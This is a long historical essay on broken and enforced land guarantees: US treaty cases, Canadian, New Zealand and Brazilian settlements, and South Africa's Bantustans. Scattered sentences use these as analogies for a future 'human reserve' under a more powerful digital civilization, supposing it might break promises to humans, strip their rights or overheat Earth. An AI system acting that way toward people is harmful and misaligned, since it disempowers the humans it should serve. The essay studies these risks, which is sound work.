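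Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale. The president opened the land to settlers in August 1901, while the case was still pending. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe by passing a law. It did not examine the signatures or the alleged fraud, because it treated Congress's decision as final. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment". The Court said that if the law had harmed the tribes, they would have to ask Congress for a remedy.

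The Court argued that a rule always requiring tribal consent might leave Congress helpless in an emergency, and that Congress could already override treaties with foreign countries. But a foreign country can retaliate or stop honoring the treaty itself. The Kiowa could do neither, so the same legal power was far more dangerous to them.

The ruling also bears on Assadi's and Grace's claim that robbing one group frightens other owners. It applied to tribes as "wards of the government", so it gave a farmer in Ohio no reason to worry about his own title. The Court had written into law the kind of obvious dividing line that Grace warns about.

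According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934, while tribal land as a whole fell by about 65%. In 1955, the Indian Claims Commission awarded the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes $2 million.

In the Black Hills case, the Supreme Court dropped the presumption that Congress had acted in good faith. Courts now have to look at the evidence and order compensation if Congress took treaty land without trying to pay what it was worth. This was an improvement, but Congress kept the power to take the land. In the end, the treaty gave the Sioux a right to payment. Some tribes lacked even that right, because the Constitution does not require payment for land that a tribe occupied but the government never formally recognised as the tribe's.

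### Termination

In the 1950s Congress began to abolish the tribes' special status. It declared in a 1953 resolution that Native people should have the same laws, rights and duties as other citizens. It then ended federal recognition of more than 100 tribes and bands, which together held well over a million acres.

The policy was called termination. No gold rush prompted it, though some of the tribes had valuable timber. The Menominee of Wisconsin owned a forest and a sawmill. After termination took effect in 1961, they had to pay property taxes, and the company that managed their land sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. Congress restored their status in 1973. The Klamath of Oregon lost a large pine forest, much of which became national forest. Congress restored their status in 1986 but did not return the land.

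Supporters of termination talked about equality, and some of them meant it. They thought that separate land and laws kept Native people poor and dependent. A friendly government could therefore be almost as dangerous to a tribe as a greedy one. Fletcher (2026), in *Restoring Inaawendewin to the Trust Relationship*, describes federal policy on the duty to protect tribes as having "vacillated wildly". A human reserve meant to last for centuries would have to survive every such change in policy, and it might face the same argument about equality from neighbours who had no use for its land but regarded the reserve as an unfair privilege.

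### How much land went, and what kind

The best attempt to measure the total loss is *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (*Science*, 2021), by Farrell, Burow and colleagues. They used treaties, court records, government archives and tribes' own publications to map where each tribe in the contiguous United States had once lived, then compared that area with the tribe's present land in census data.

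Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres. Their recognised areas now cover about 427,000 square kilometres, a fall of 93.9%. If land that several tribes shared is counted once for each of them, the fall is 98.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land at all. Tribes with recognised land have an average of 2.6% of their former area, and a median of 0.4%. The old and new lands are an average of 239 kilometres apart.

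These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's historical land if the tribe had lived in any part of it, which makes the losses look larger. Gaps in the old records make them look smaller. The present-day area includes much of Oklahoma, where other people own most of the land. That area is about 105 million acres, nearly twice what the government holds in trust. Counting only trust land would put the total loss at about 97%.

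The study also found that present-day tribal lands get about 23% less rain than the historical ones and have nearly two more days a year above 38 °C. They are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins, or 24% if Oklahoma is left out. But they are lower and flatter, which usually helps farming, and their average wildfire risk is about the same.

Most of these removals happened before anyone was looking for oil, so officials can't have chosen the land for lacking it, though they often chose places that looked poor at the time. The oil result therefore doesn't prove that settlers took the best land and left the worst. Tribes lost more than nine-tenths of their land, and settlers took good and bad land alike, so differences in quality can explain only a small part of the loss. The Kiowa figures fit the idea that tribes with attractive farmland lost more than others under allotment, but one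 reservation isn't enough to establish it. Farrell and colleagues call for more research on what happened in particular places.

### From a gold strike to a cheque

The Black Hills gained new value, outsiders trespassed, and the army stopped keeping them out. The government then forced an agreement on the Sioux, and compensation came long afterwards. Before 1877, nobody had to propose openly that the United States break its treaty with the Sioux, because each official could say he was dealing with a situation somebody else had created. By the time Congress acted, thousands of miners were already in the hills, and taking away the Sioux's rights looked more practical than making the miners leave.

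Other cases skipped stages. In Georgia the state government was the trespasser, and the forced bargain included a payment. Congress sold the Kiowa's surplus land before most settlers had arrived. The third stage, policing, seems to have been a determined government's easiest chance to save the Black Hills. The army was strong enough to turn back a few parties of prospectors in 1874, but few people in Washington, if any, would gain from giving that order year after year, since the miners could vote, unlike the Sioux.

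The signature rule was not used until the fourth stage, when the people whose consent it required no longer had horses, guns or food of their own. A right to refuse gives little protection to people who can't survive refusing, and residents of a human reserve who lived on outside payments would be in that position from the start.

Compensation came too late to deter the officials who took the land. Grant died in 1885, and taxpayers who were not yet born in 1877 paid for his decision. A faster court with the power to return land might have deterred the government, but the Indian Claims Commission could award only money.

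Land keeps becoming valuable for new reasons. *How the Rush to Mine the Metal of the Future* (Hansel, Samon Ros and Myskow, 2026) reports that companies have staked claims for more than 100 lithium mines in the United States, and that tribes are among the people most affected. In Idaho, the company Simplot wants to acquire federal land near Pocatello through a land exchange and store phosphate processing waste there. Courts have blocked the exchange because the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes have treaty rights there. *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (Idaho Capital Sun, 2026) reports that the exchange is now in a military budget bill and that the tribes are fighting the exchange in Congress. Their reservation is Fort Hall, whose name was on the bill that opened the Kiowa's land in 1900.

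## Indigenous land guarantees that held or were later enforced

Governments have sometimes ignored a promise for a century and then started to keep it. Courts in the United States and Canada have enforced treaties from the 1830s and 1850, New Zealand has paid compensation for breaches of an 1840 treaty, and Brazil has secured large territories under its 1988 constitution for peoples who mostly never had a treaty. None of these peoples got back most of what they had lost, but in each case the more powerful side gave up something it could have kept.

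### The reservation Congress never abolished

The Creek, also called the Muscogee, lost their land in Georgia and Alabama in the same wave of removals as the Cherokee. In an 1833 treaty, the US government promised them a "permanent home" in what is now Oklahoma. In 1852 it gave them a deed to the land, so the Creek Nation, unlike many tribes, owned its territory outright. In an 1856 treaty, the government also promised that no part of the territory would ever belong to a state.

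By 1900 more than 300,000 settlers had moved into the lands of the Creek and four neighbouring tribes, outnumbering the tribes' members by more than three to one. Congress closed the Creek courts and divided the land among individual members, many of whom sold it. In 1907 it made the whole area part of the new state of Oklahoma. The state then prosecuted crimes there as if the reservation no longer existed.

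Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation whom Oklahoma had convicted of sexually abusing a child, argued that the state had no right to try him. Federal law requires serious crimes by Native people on a reservation to be tried in federal court, and McGirt had committed his crimes within the old Creek borders. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him, 5–4. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only Congress can abolish a reservation, and that it has to say so clearly. Congress had broken many promises to the Creek, but it had never passed a law ending their reservation.

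Chief Justice John Roberts objected that Congress had dismantled the tribe's government to create a state, and that everyone at the time understood this. He added that the Creek Nation had accepted until recently that the reservation was gone. His argument is fairly convincing as history. Gorsuch answered that breaking a law, even for a long time, does not change it.

The result therefore depended heavily on the wording of old documents. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the region, the 10th Circuit (2026), ruled that Congress had abolished the reservation of another Oklahoma tribe, the Citizen Potawatomi. Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit rejects habeas claim over disestablished reservation* explains that the tribe had agreed in 1891 to "cede, relinquish and forever and absolutely surrender" its interests in the land.

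The *McGirt* ruling ended Oklahoma's power to prosecute Native people for crimes on the Creek reservation, but it did not return any land. Most of Tulsa lies inside the reservation, and its homeowners still own their homes. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations. About two million people live in the affected area, most of them not Native. Tribal courts now handle far more cases, as KGOU reported of the Choctaw courts in *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

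Congress can still abolish the Creek reservation, as *Lone Wolf* allows, but a majority in both houses would have to vote for a bill that said so. That requirement protects the reservation from secret decisions like Grant's confidential order letting miners into the Black Hills. The tribes also have allies who would oppose such a bill. Oklahoma has signed hundreds of agreements with them on matters such as policing, taxes and vehicle registration, and a former governor and several state legislators joined a brief supporting the Creek Nation in *McGirt*.

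### How Oklahoma won some of it back

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the five justices in the *McGirt* majority, died two months after the ruling, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, again by five votes to four, that Oklahoma as well as the federal government may prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on a reservation. Oklahoma's courts had held that only the federal government could.

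There was a practical case for the ruling. Oklahoma expected to hand over more than 18,000 cases a year, and federal prosecutors in the two most affected districts were opening only 22% and 31% of the felony cases referred to them. But the majority also declared that reservations are part of the surrounding state, and that courts had long ago abandoned John Marshall's view in *Worcester* that reservations are separate from it. Fletcher saw this as a break with centuries of practice (*In 5-4 ruling, court dramatically expands the power of states*).

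The next dispute was over taxes. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives on the reservation and works for the tribe, argued that she owed no state income tax, relying on a Supreme Court precedent about the Navajo. Oklahoma's highest court ruled against her in 2025. According to *The Oklahoma Bar Journal August 2026* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court relisted her petition nine times before declining, without comment, to hear it in April 2026. NonDoc's *SCOTUS Stroble petition denied* (2026) describes the result as a reservation for criminal law but mostly not for civil law. Governor Kevin Stitt called the outcome fair to all four million Oklahomans because nobody's tax bill would depend on race. The tribe's chief, David Hill, replied that membership in a tribal nation is citizenship, not race.

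On 17 November 2026 the Muscogee argued in a federal appeals court that they have the authority to prosecute Native people from other tribes (Pablo 2026, *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*). The court was also due to hear a case that day that could decide whether the Osage still have a reservation (Pablo 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). A lower-court judge had refused to reopen a 2009 ruling against the Osage but suggested that they bring a new version of the lawsuit (KGOU, *Federal judge declines to confirm Osage Nation's reservation*).

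### Four dollars a year

In 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior gave up a large territory to the British Crown in the two Robinson treaties. In return they received reserves, hunting and fishing rights, a lump sum and a perpetual yearly payment. The payment was to rise if the land produced enough revenue for the government to pay more without making a loss. Increases above £1 ($4) a person were at the Crown's discretion.

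The government raised the payment to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again, while mining and logging companies made fortunes from the land. Canadian output per person was then very roughly $100 a year, so $4 was about 4% of it. Output per person is now about $75,000, and $4 is about 0.005% of that. If a fixed payment *a* starts beside an output per person of *y*₀, and output doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years the payment's share is

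$$\frac{a}{y_0}\,2^{-t/D}$$

Canada's output per person in current dollars has doubled about every 16 years since 1875. In a digital economy that doubled every year, a fixed payment would shrink as much relative to output in less than ten years as the Anishinaabe payment did in 150.

Inflation accounts for only part of the decline. A payment that had kept up with prices would be very roughly $100 today, still only about 0.13% of output per person. People living on such an income could keep buying the same food and medicine, but they would fall steadily further behind in bidding for land or hiring lawyers, because those prices tend to rise with their neighbours' incomes. The residents of a human reserve would do better with a fixed percentage of the digital economy.

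The Anishinaabe had negotiated something like that, but had let the payer decide when an increase was due. For decades they could hardly challenge the payer's decisions. Between 1927 and 1951, Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for an Indigenous claim without the government's permission. Their position improved in 1982, when Canada wrote existing treaty rights into its constitution. The Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014.

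In *Ontario v. Restoule* (2024), Canada's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Anishinaabe and called the $4 payments a mockery of the treaty promise. It held that the Crown must regularly consider whether it can afford an increase, and that courts can review its decisions. Before the ruling, the Huron nations had settled their claim for past payments for C$10 billion, split equally between Ontario and the federal government. The court gave the governments six months to agree on a figure with the Superior nations or set one themselves. In January 2025 they set it at C$3.6 billion. The Superior nations rejected the figure and went back to court. Their expert witness, Joseph Stiglitz, had estimated the debt at up to about C$126 billion.

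### New Zealand's treaty

More than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown in 1840. Its English text guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished to keep them. There were then perhaps 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers, but by about 1860 settlers outnumbered Māori.

The Crown fought several Māori tribes in the 1860s and confiscated more than a million hectares. From 1865 a new court turned land that Māori held in common into titles that individuals could sell, much as allotment later did in the United States. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi as "a simple nullity". By 1939 Māori owned about 9% of the North Island and 1% of the South Island.

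Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, as thousands of Māori protesters were marching the length of the North Island. At first the tribunal could examine only new breaches of the treaty, but in 1985 Parliament let it examine breaches going back to 1840. Most of its findings are only recommendations. The government negotiates a settlement with each group, and Parliament passes the settlement into law. Settlements usually include an apology, some money and some Crown land.

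The settlements are small compared with the losses. Waikato-Tainui, a group of tribes from which the Crown had confiscated land, settled in 1995 for NZ$170 million, or 1.4% of the land's estimated value of about NZ$12 billion. All the settlements together total about NZ$3 billion, less than New Zealand now spends on old-age pensions in two months.

Ngāi Tahu, the tribe in Waldron's example, also accepted NZ$170 million, in 1998. Both groups had insisted on a clause that gives them a fixed percentage of all settlements once the total passes NZ$1 billion in 1994 dollars. The clause has brought them hundreds of millions more. It worked much better than the Robinson treaties' promise because it relied on a sum that anyone could check. Ngāi Tahu invested its settlement, and its assets have grown to around NZ$2 billion. Capital that the weaker side owns can grow with the economy without anyone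 having to approve each increase.

Almost no New Zealand laws are entrenched, so a bare majority in Parliament could undo most of this. In 2024 the small ACT party introduced the Treaty Principles Bill, which would have redefined what the treaty means in law. Māori groups would have had rights that differed from other people's only where a settlement law provided for them. Like Stitt in Oklahoma, ACT's leader, David Seymour, appealed to equality. About 42,000 people marched to Parliament to oppose the bill, and a committee received about 300,000 submissions, roughly 90% of them against it. In April 2025 Parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11.

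Māori make up more than a sixth of the population and have had their own seats in Parliament since the 1860s, which helps explain why the larger parties would not support ACT. But six months later the same Parliament made it harder for Māori groups to win customary title to stretches of coast.

### Title and trespass in the Amazon

Brazil's constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to the lands they traditionally occupy and requires the federal government to mark their boundaries. The process has several stages and can take decades. A people gets full title only when the president approves the territory.

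In *Collective Property Rights Reduce Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside territorial borders with forest just outside. Deforestation was about two-thirds lower inside the border where a people had full title, but they found no such effect where the titling process was incomplete. The difference makes sense because full title gives a community a much stronger basis for demanding that police remove intruders. However, an earlier study, *Indigenous Land Rights and Deforestation* (2017) by Ariel BenYishay and colleagues, found no effect from formal recognition. One possible reason is that many of the territories it covered were remote and faced little clearing that title could have prevented.

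Legal title also does little if the police don't enforce it. The Yanomami have had full title since 1992, but by 2022 about 20,000 illegal gold miners were working on their land. President Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022) sympathised with the miners and approved no new Indigenous territories. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, sent forces to drive the miners out, although the Yanomami's legal rights had not changed.

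Brazilians still disagree about which lands qualify. Farming interests support a rule called the *marco temporal* (time limit), under which a people can claim only land it occupied or was actively disputing on 5 October 1988, when the constitution took effect. Supporters say that landowners need certainty, and some farmers did buy their land from the state in good faith. But the rule would also reward anyone who had driven Indigenous people off their land early enough. The leading case concerned the Xokleng of southern Brazil, who were hunted by gunmen in the pay of settlers in the early twentieth century.

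The Supreme Court rejected the time limit by nine votes to two in September 2023. Congress passed it as a law anyway and then overrode Lula's veto. In December 2025 the Senate voted to put the time limit into the constitution and sent the amendment to the lower house. About a week later, the court struck down the time limit in the 2023 law. The court has used the constitution to defend Indigenous Brazilians, but an amendment could weaken that protection.

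### Who enforced the promises, and at what price

Judges, voters and politicians on the stronger side, rather than any foreign power, enforced these guarantees, usually after the protected people had spent decades suing and protesting. The group that mattered most varied by country. Māori had enough votes to worry New Zealand's main parties. Indigenous people are less than 1% of Brazil's population, too few to win an election on their own, so they have depended on judges, environmentalists and a sympathetic president.

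Delay also made enforcement easier. The C$10 billion Huron settlement is about 0.3% of Canada's current annual GDP, and neither *McGirt* nor the New Zealand settlements evicted private landowners. Claims in Brazil are harder to honour because doing so can mean removing farmers from land they are using. The result so far fits the pattern of the Black Hills. About 98% of Brazil's recognised Indigenous land is in the Amazon region, much of it far from the main farming areas. Indigenous peoples in the richer farmland of the south and centre-west are still waiting for small territories.

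These peoples were also citizens of the states that had wronged them, and could vote, train as lawyers and marry into the majority. Stroble's lawyers and the marchers in Wellington were appealing to people who shared their courts and often their families. Residents of a closed human reserve might lack these advantages, which supports Grace's and Assadi's case for keeping humans and digital minds under the same law.

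The claimants also had to survive long enough to receive compensation. The Anishinaabe waited 149 years after their last annuity increase, but they still had reserves to live on. If a digital civilization broke its promise by overheating Earth, everyone it owed compensation might die.

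## South Africa's Bantustans: homelands as an instrument of exclusion

For about thirty years, South Africa's white government tried to make Black South Africans citizens of separate states. It created ten "homelands", which critics called Bantustans, and between 1976 and 1981 it declared four of them independent: Transkei, Bophuthatswana, Venda and Ciskei. Each had a flag, a president and an army. The people assigned to these states lost their South African citizenship, even if they had never lived there.

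The United States broke its treaties with Indigenous nations mostly because it wanted the land it had promised them. South Africa's government wanted the homelands to exist because Black people with countries of their own would have a weaker claim to the other 87% of South Africa. A digital civilization might offer humans a reserve for the same reason, if accepting it meant giving up their rights everywhere else.

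### How the law turned citizens into foreigners

The Natives Land Act of 1913 set aside about 7% of the country as reserves for Black people, who made up about two-thirds of the population, and restricted their right to buy or rent land elsewhere. *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025) explains that the act mostly confirmed what white settlers had already taken, and that officials enforced it unevenly. White farmers supported it because they wanted less competition from Black farmers. The act also stopped white people from buying land inside the reserves, and some Black leaders, including the newspaper editor John Tengo Jabavu, thought reserves might at least prevent further losses.

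A second land act, in 1936, let the government buy land to expand the reserves to about 13% of the country. In the same year, parliament took Black voters in the Cape off the common electoral roll and let them elect only a few white representatives. Black South Africans as a whole got an advisory council, which its members called a "toy telephone" because nothing they said seemed to reach the government.

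The National Party won the 1948 election with the slogan "apartheid", or separateness. Its Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 abolished the Natives Representative Council and gave local power to chiefs, whom white officials could appoint or dismiss. In 1959 another act divided Black South Africans into eight "national units" by language and culture, promised each unit self-government, and ended their remaining representation in parliament.

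The *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970* assigned a homeland to every Black person who did not already have one. People became citizens of the area where they were born or lived. Anyone else could be assigned to an area because they spoke a language used there, had relatives there or because of their "cultural or racial background". A woman who had spent her whole life in Johannesburg could therefore become a citizen of a place she had never seen. She could object, but a government minister had the final say.

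Under the 1970 homeland citizenship act, Black people kept their South African citizenship. The act provides that homeland citizens "remain for all purposes" citizens of the Republic. Historians and economists often write that it ended their citizenship, as the economist Peter Courtney does in *Invisible Borders — Persisting Scars* (2026). In the parliamentary debate, recorded in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1970), a government member defended the bill by distinguishing local citizenship from nationality under international law. People lost their South African citizenship later, when their homeland became independent and parliament passed a separate law about its status. Because the 1970 act had already sorted them into groups, each of those laws could make a whole group foreigners in a day.

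Steve Tshwete, an opponent of apartheid, became a foreigner this way. He was born near Johannesburg in 1938 and lived outside East London, on land that was not part of Ciskei. According to the Supreme Court of South Africa's *Tshwete v Minister of Home Affairs* (1987), he stopped being a South African on 4 December 1981, when Ciskei became independent. The government exempted Ciskeians from needing visas and residence permits, but in November 1984 it withdrew Tshwete's exemption by letter. He then needed a permit to keep living in his home.

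The government hoped to strip all Black South Africans of their citizenship. A 1978 newspaper profile in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, reported that Connie Mulder, then the minister responsible for the homelands, had told parliament that one day there would be no Black South African citizens. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) quotes Mulder as saying that Black people with a legal right to live in the cities would no longer qualify for it "because they will all be aliens".

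### The case for separate countries

The government argued that South Africa had no Black majority, only a number of nations, each too small to outvote the rest. It counted white Afrikaners as one of these nations, entitled to rule themselves like the Zulu or the Tswana. European empires were giving their African colonies independence, and South Africa claimed to be doing the same. Mulder added that the policy gave Black people better careers than American integration did. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. better for blacks than U.S.* (1978) reported him as saying that the homelands had Black prime ministers, while no Black American had risen higher than ambassador to the United Nations.

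Another argument relied on false history. A Union of South Africa delegate told the United Nations that Black and white settlers had reached an almost empty country from opposite ends at about the same time. In fact, Black farmers had been living south of the Limpopo River for more than a thousand years when the Dutch founded Cape Town in 1652.

Some Black South Africans wanted homelands. Evans describes how local campaigns helped create two of the ten, KaNgwane and KwaNdebele, and how jobs as teachers, nurses and clerks in the new governments gave thousands of families a secure income. These people used a policy they had not chosen, and many later went on strike against it.

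Prime Minister John Vorster, who pushed the homelands towards independence, was franker in private. He told a party meeting in 1966 that the party's main principle was to preserve Afrikaner identity in a white sovereign state, and that separate development was "merely a means to achieve and to perpetuate this".

### Land, money and work

By 1970 Black people were about 70% of the population. If everyone had lived where the law assigned them, with 13.7% of the land in the homelands, a Black South African's share of land compared with everyone else's would have been

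$$\frac{13.7/70}{86.3/30} \approx 0.07$$

or about one-fifteenth.

Courtney finds that the former homelands get more rain and have better soil, on average, than the provinces around them, so the land was not especially poor to begin with. But the topsoil is more degraded just inside their borders than just outside, which he attributes to overcrowding and neglect.

Most homelands were also in pieces. Bophuthatswana became independent as about six separate blocks, one of them hundreds of kilometres from the rest. Transkei and Ciskei were both meant for the Xhosa-speaking "nation", and Transkei's leader, Kaiser Matanzima, wanted to join them. The government would not make white farmers give up the profitable dairy land in between, so the two territories became separate countries.

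In 1955 a government commission recommended investing heavily in farms and factories in the reserves to make them viable. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge of them, refused to spend on that scale. The homelands collected little tax and depended on money from the South African government. In 1978 Transkei broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa over a land dispute, although South Africa was funding most of its budget.

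People in the homelands lived largely on wages earned outside them. By 1990, according to Courtney, about 80% of men aged 25 to 50 were away. Migrants sent home about a quarter of their earnings, which made up 45–60% of the homelands' national income. Employers could pay less because families in the homelands housed the workers' children and looked after workers who were old or sick. Marxist historians such as Harold Wolpe thought mining companies had designed the system to keep wages low. Evans finds that white farmers lobbied harder for it than mining companies did, and that by the 1960s the government's main concern was to keep Black people out of the cities.

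### Counting the removals

The government filled the homelands partly by force. Police loaded families onto trucks, sometimes at gunpoint, and left them at sites without running water or clinics. Other families left white-owned farms before the owners could evict them. Officials called these departures voluntary.

The best-known count of forced removals comes from the Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists. In five volumes published in 1983, they estimated that the state had moved about 3.5 million people since 1960. They listed removals by region and by cause, such as eviction from white-owned farms, the clearing of Black-owned land in "white" areas, and expulsion from cities. They also surveyed households in 1980 and 1981, and summarized the results in *The Surplus People* (1985). Farm evictions were the largest category, at about 1.1 million people, and probably the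 least certain, because farmers often left no record of them.

The 3.5 million includes more than 860,000 people whom the government moved under the Group Areas Act, according to Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals*, so it is not the number sent to the homelands, although writers sometimes treat it that way. The Act divided towns by race, and most of the people it displaced were Coloured (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) or Indian and stayed in the same city. Without the Group Areas removals, the total is about 2.7 million. Evans gives a similar figure of 2.5 million people relocated to settlements in or near the homelands between 1960 and 1980. The government itself conceded a figure of almost two million Black people, according to South African History Online (2012). The government and its critics therefore disagreed more about how many people had been forced to move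 than about how many had moved.

The homelands' population rose from 4.7 million in 1960 to 11.3 million in 1980. In tiny Qwaqwa, the population grew from 24,000 to about 400,000 in twelve years, mostly because people were evicted from nearby farms. Many of the new arrivals were women, children and old people, whom officials classed as surplus to the labour market. Babies died of malnutrition and dirty water at Dimbaza, in Ciskei. A 1974 documentary about Dimbaza embarrassed the government into building factories there.

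### Recognition and collapse

On the day Transkei became independent, the UN General Assembly voted 134 to none, with the United States abstaining, to call on all governments not to recognise it. The Organisation of African Unity took the same position. Botswana's president, Seretse Khama, turned down an alliance with Bophuthatswana, calling it a "child of apartheid". The four independent homelands recognised one another, but no country except South Africa ever recognised any of them.

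This outcome was less certain than it looks now. For years, British and American leaders would not rule out recognition, and Israel supported several homeland governments. Refusing to recognise the homelands took no soldiers and hardly any money, and it denied the South African government the respectability it hoped for, but it did not restore anyone's citizenship. In Tshwete's case, the judge noted that no state had recognised Ciskei, called this "an entirely different matter", and treated Tshwete as a foreigner.

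The government began to reverse the policy in 1986. It ended the pass laws, which had required Black people to carry permits to be in the cities. Parliament also offered citizenship again to people from the four independent homelands who lived permanently in South Africa, but those who had stayed in the homelands remained foreigners.

By then the homelands were hard to govern. Their secondary schools had educated a generation of activists, and their police and civil servants wanted the same pay as South Africans, which only the South African government could afford. Soldiers seized power in Transkei in 1987 and in Ciskei and Venda in 1990. In September 1992 Ciskei's troops fired on a crowd demanding free political activity, and 29 people died. Bophuthatswana and Ciskei resisted rejoining South Africa until March 1994, when their police and soldiers mutinied.

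All ten homelands ceased to exist on 27 April 1994, during the first election in which every adult could vote. KwaZulu's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, had threatened to boycott the election, and a last-minute deal put the homeland's land into a trust under the Zulu king. The trust still holds about 30% of the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

### What the borders still do

About 29.5% of South Africans live in the former homelands, where wages are still low. Mudiriza and Edwards (2020), in *The persistence of apartheid regional wage disparities in South Africa*, compared wages across 354 regions between 1996 and 2011. Distance from customers explained part of the gap, but wages in the homelands were lower even after controlling for it. *Long-run spatial inequality in South Africa* (2018) adds that densely settled places usually attract industry, but the homelands did not, despite their density.

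Comparisons of this kind can't easily separate the effect of the homelands from other differences between regions. Courtney tries to do this by comparing schools within ten kilometres on either side of the former KwaZulu border. Climate, language and the job market are nearly the same on both sides, but until 1994 different education departments ran the schools. He then compares the result with those from borders that never surrounded a homeland. He estimates that going to school on the KwaZulu side still reduced school completion by 10% in 2021.

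The end of the apartheid curriculum didn't close the gap. Students on both sides who started school after 1994 do better in their final exams, but schools outside the old border improved by about 1.5 points more, a difference just short of statistical significance. One weakness of the design is that people can cross the border. If ambitious families moved a few kilometres to better schools, part of the gap reflects who stayed behind.

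Courtney also used satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity near the borders of nine homelands. KwaZulu and KaNgwane have caught up with their surroundings since 1993, so light and schooling don't always go together. The gap in brightness widened significantly only in Ciskei, Bophuthatswana and Venda, which had all been nominally independent. They may have had more to lose in 1994, when their governments closed and the subsidies for their factories ended. But Transkei, the fourth nominally independent homeland, shows no clear change, and nine cases are too few to confirm the explanation.

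However, Abel's *Long-Run Effects of Forced Resettlement* (2019) found that people who live near former resettlement camps have more trust in people they know than those who live farther away in the same homeland. Families who arrived with nothing may have had to rely on their neighbours.

### Telling a homeland from a device for removing rights

A separate territory can be poor and still be genuine. The former British territories of Botswana, Lesotho and Eswatini also sent workers to South African mines, and Transkei was larger than Lesotho or Eswatini. Five features of the Bantustans help explain why the world did not accept them as it accepted those three countries.

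Homeland independence raised a problem of consent. In Transkei's first election, in 1963, opponents of separate development won most of the 45 elected seats. But the assembly also had 64 seats for chiefs, and Matanzima, who supported the policy, became chief minister by 54 votes to 49. Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1976) records an opposition member's objection, during the debate on Transkei's independence, that too few people had voted for anyone to call it a real act of self-determination. Homelands could refuse independence, and the people of the six that never took it kept their South African citizenship. But each homeland's leaders made that decision on behalf of many people who lived elsewhere and had never accepted them as leaders.

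Land is adequate only if there is enough for everyone the territory is meant to serve. The South African government could make a homeland look viable by counting only the people living there, even though it had assigned many more people to it. Wealth is not enough either, since Bophuthatswana had some of the world's richest platinum deposits and its people still lost their South African citizenship, as people assigned to other homelands did.

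A territory adds to people's rights if they keep their existing citizenship and replaces those rights if they lose it. A member of the Muscogee Nation can vote for both the tribe's chief and the president of the United States, while a citizen of Ciskei could vote only in Ciskei. People sometimes willingly give up an old citizenship when their country becomes independent, so losing it suggests that the independence is a sham mainly when they never agreed to the loss.

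The freedom to live outside a reserved territory matters because many people will always have reasons to. In the 1977 debate on Bophuthatswana, a member complained that 64% of Tswana people lived permanently outside their homelands, and that independence would do nothing for them except take away their citizenship (Hansard, *House of Assembly*, 1977). The homeland would have been an option for them if they had kept the right to live and work where they were, but without that right the police could send them there.

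The last mark of exclusion is that white officials drew the homelands' borders. They left the best farms and nearly all the cities outside, and moved people when the population didn't match the map.

Some of these marks matter more than others. Many American reservations have too little land inside borders that outsiders drew, but their members are citizens who can live anywhere in the country. Bad borders and poor land make a homeland serve its residents badly, but it becomes a means of removing rights when people lose their citizenship and their freedom to live elsewhere without their consent.

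Moravec's residence rule, which would banish from Earth anyone who outgrew human limits, meets these criteria well for the people who stay, because they vote on the limits. The exiles would have plenty of room but would lose their citizenship and their home. Someone who chose to become a giant machine arguably agreed to this. Ines, who needed her artificial brain to survive, would have had about as much choice as a family that left its farm just before the trucks came to remove it.

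## Protectorates and guarantees given to former rulers

Tswana communities with much the same language and customs lived on both sides of the Molopo River when Britain took control of the area in 1885. In 1895 Britain handed the southern side to the Cape Colony, which later became part of South Africa. The South African government declared the Tswana people there citizens of Bophuthatswana, one of its Bantustans, in 1977. Britain kept the northern side as the Bechuanaland Protectorate and prevented South Africa from taking it over. The protectorate became independent as Botswana in 1966.

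India's princes and the white minority in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) held power and gave it up in return for written promises. Their position was closer to that of humans today, who could still bargain before digital minds become stronger.

### Three territories South Africa never got

Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland came under British rule in different ways. King Moshoeshoe I of the Basotho asked for protection while he was losing a war against the Orange Free State, a republic of white settlers. By the time Britain annexed Basutoland in 1868, the settlers had taken much of its best farmland. Britain passed the territory to the Cape Colony in 1871. In 1880 the Cape ordered the Basotho to hand in their guns. They fought instead, the Cape could not defeat them, and Britain took the territory back in 1884.

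Bechuanaland's chiefs relied on British public opinion. In 1895 the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes wanted his company, which already governed Rhodesia, to take over the protectorate. Three chiefs, Khama III, Sebele I and Bathoen I, sailed to Britain and spent weeks speaking to churches and temperance societies. The government agreed to keep most of their land under the Crown if they accepted a tax and gave up a strip for a railway. A few months later Rhodes's men launched a failed invasion of the Transvaal, another settler republic, from the protectorate, and the British government no longer wanted to give him more territory.

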